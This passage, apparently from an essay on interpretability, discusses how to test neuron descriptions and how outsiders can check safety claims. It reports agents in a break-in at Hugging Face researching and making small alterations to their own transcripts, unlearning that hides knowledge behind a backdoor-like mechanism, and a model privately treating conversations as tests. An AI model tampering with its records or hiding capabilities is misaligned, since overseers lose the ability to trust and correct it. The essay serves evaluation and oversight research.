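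The post also suggests that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt. This standard would rule out many apparent successes. If a unit responds to a plainly worded request for weapons, anyone can see the danger without looking inside the network. The unit becomes valuable when it responds to a disguised request, or to a plan that the model hasn't written down.

Ordinary text still belongs in the test because most false alarms come from it. The test needs separate samples of harmful and ordinary text to measure misses and false alarms. If a detector catches all of 300 randomly chosen harmful prompts, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such prompts. To show with the same confidence that it flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless passages, we need to test it on about 3,000 of them and see no false alarms. A test with 50 passages of each kind can't establish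 either figure, even if the detector gets every passage right.

A fair test would also report results for each kind of text separately, because an average can hide complete failure on one kind. The harmless passages should include near misses such as news reports about bombings, chemistry homework and thrillers. Different people should write the descriptions and the unusual prompts, because someone who wrote a description would tend to think of cases it already covers.

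These requirements apply to all four views, but they are hardest to meet with lists of examples and clusters, which researchers draw from existing text. A search for maximal inputs can find inputs that no collection contains, so it is a useful source of test cases, even though its results summarize a unit poorly. The effect of a neuron's output vector may also change in an unusual context, so researchers need to test it there too.

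### Evidence that an outsider can check

An outsider has less reason than a developer to trust a description, and usually has less access to the network. For example, two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. As Henry recounts, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and from the agents' message board. Some agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

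Activations might have provided a check on those transcripts, but METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Henry notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report. Outsiders can't test even a good description unless they can run the model and record its activations.

Outsiders who have that access can discover that a safety claim is wrong even though the model passes the usual tests. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then cite its low scores on questions about the subject as evidence that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it,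 in some cases through a mechanism like a backdoor.

Suppose a neuron activates on questions about hacking and adds a vector that garbles the answer. The model would fail a test on hacking, but switching off that neuron would bring the correct answers back. A developer could correctly claim that the model scores badly on the test, but it would be dangerous to rely on a claim that the knowledge was gone, because anyone with the weights could switch off the neuron.

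Some claims are hard for anyone to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases in which Claude represented a conversation as a test without saying so. They couldn't confirm this directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes, so they compared the tool's readings under different conditions. The readings mentioned testing more often for actual tests than for real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. An outsider could repeat both comparisons, which makes them much better evidence than a few striking quotations. They support the claim that the tool can detect such cases, but they don't verify any single reading.

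The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A developer who wants to persuade an outsider should therefore make a narrow claim and state what kind of inputs it covers. Sharkey and colleagues connect understanding a network with being able to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. No set of examples can establish that ability.

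Real examples with their activations are best for letting an outsider check a developer's claim about a unit, provided that the outsider chooses new ones. The developer first states in writing when the unit will be active and how strongly, and the outsider then runs the network on inputs that the developer hasn't seen. Separate descriptions make the claim easier to test, because each can fail without discrediting the others. If the claim is about what the unit does, the outsider should instead change its activation and observe the output.

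It takes much less evidence to refute a claim than to support it. Suppose a developer claims that the bridge unit never responds to texts about teeth. A single sentence about a dental bridge would refute this if the unit's activation on it were 5. If the activation were 0 on 300 randomly chosen texts about teeth, the outsider could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of such texts activate the unit.
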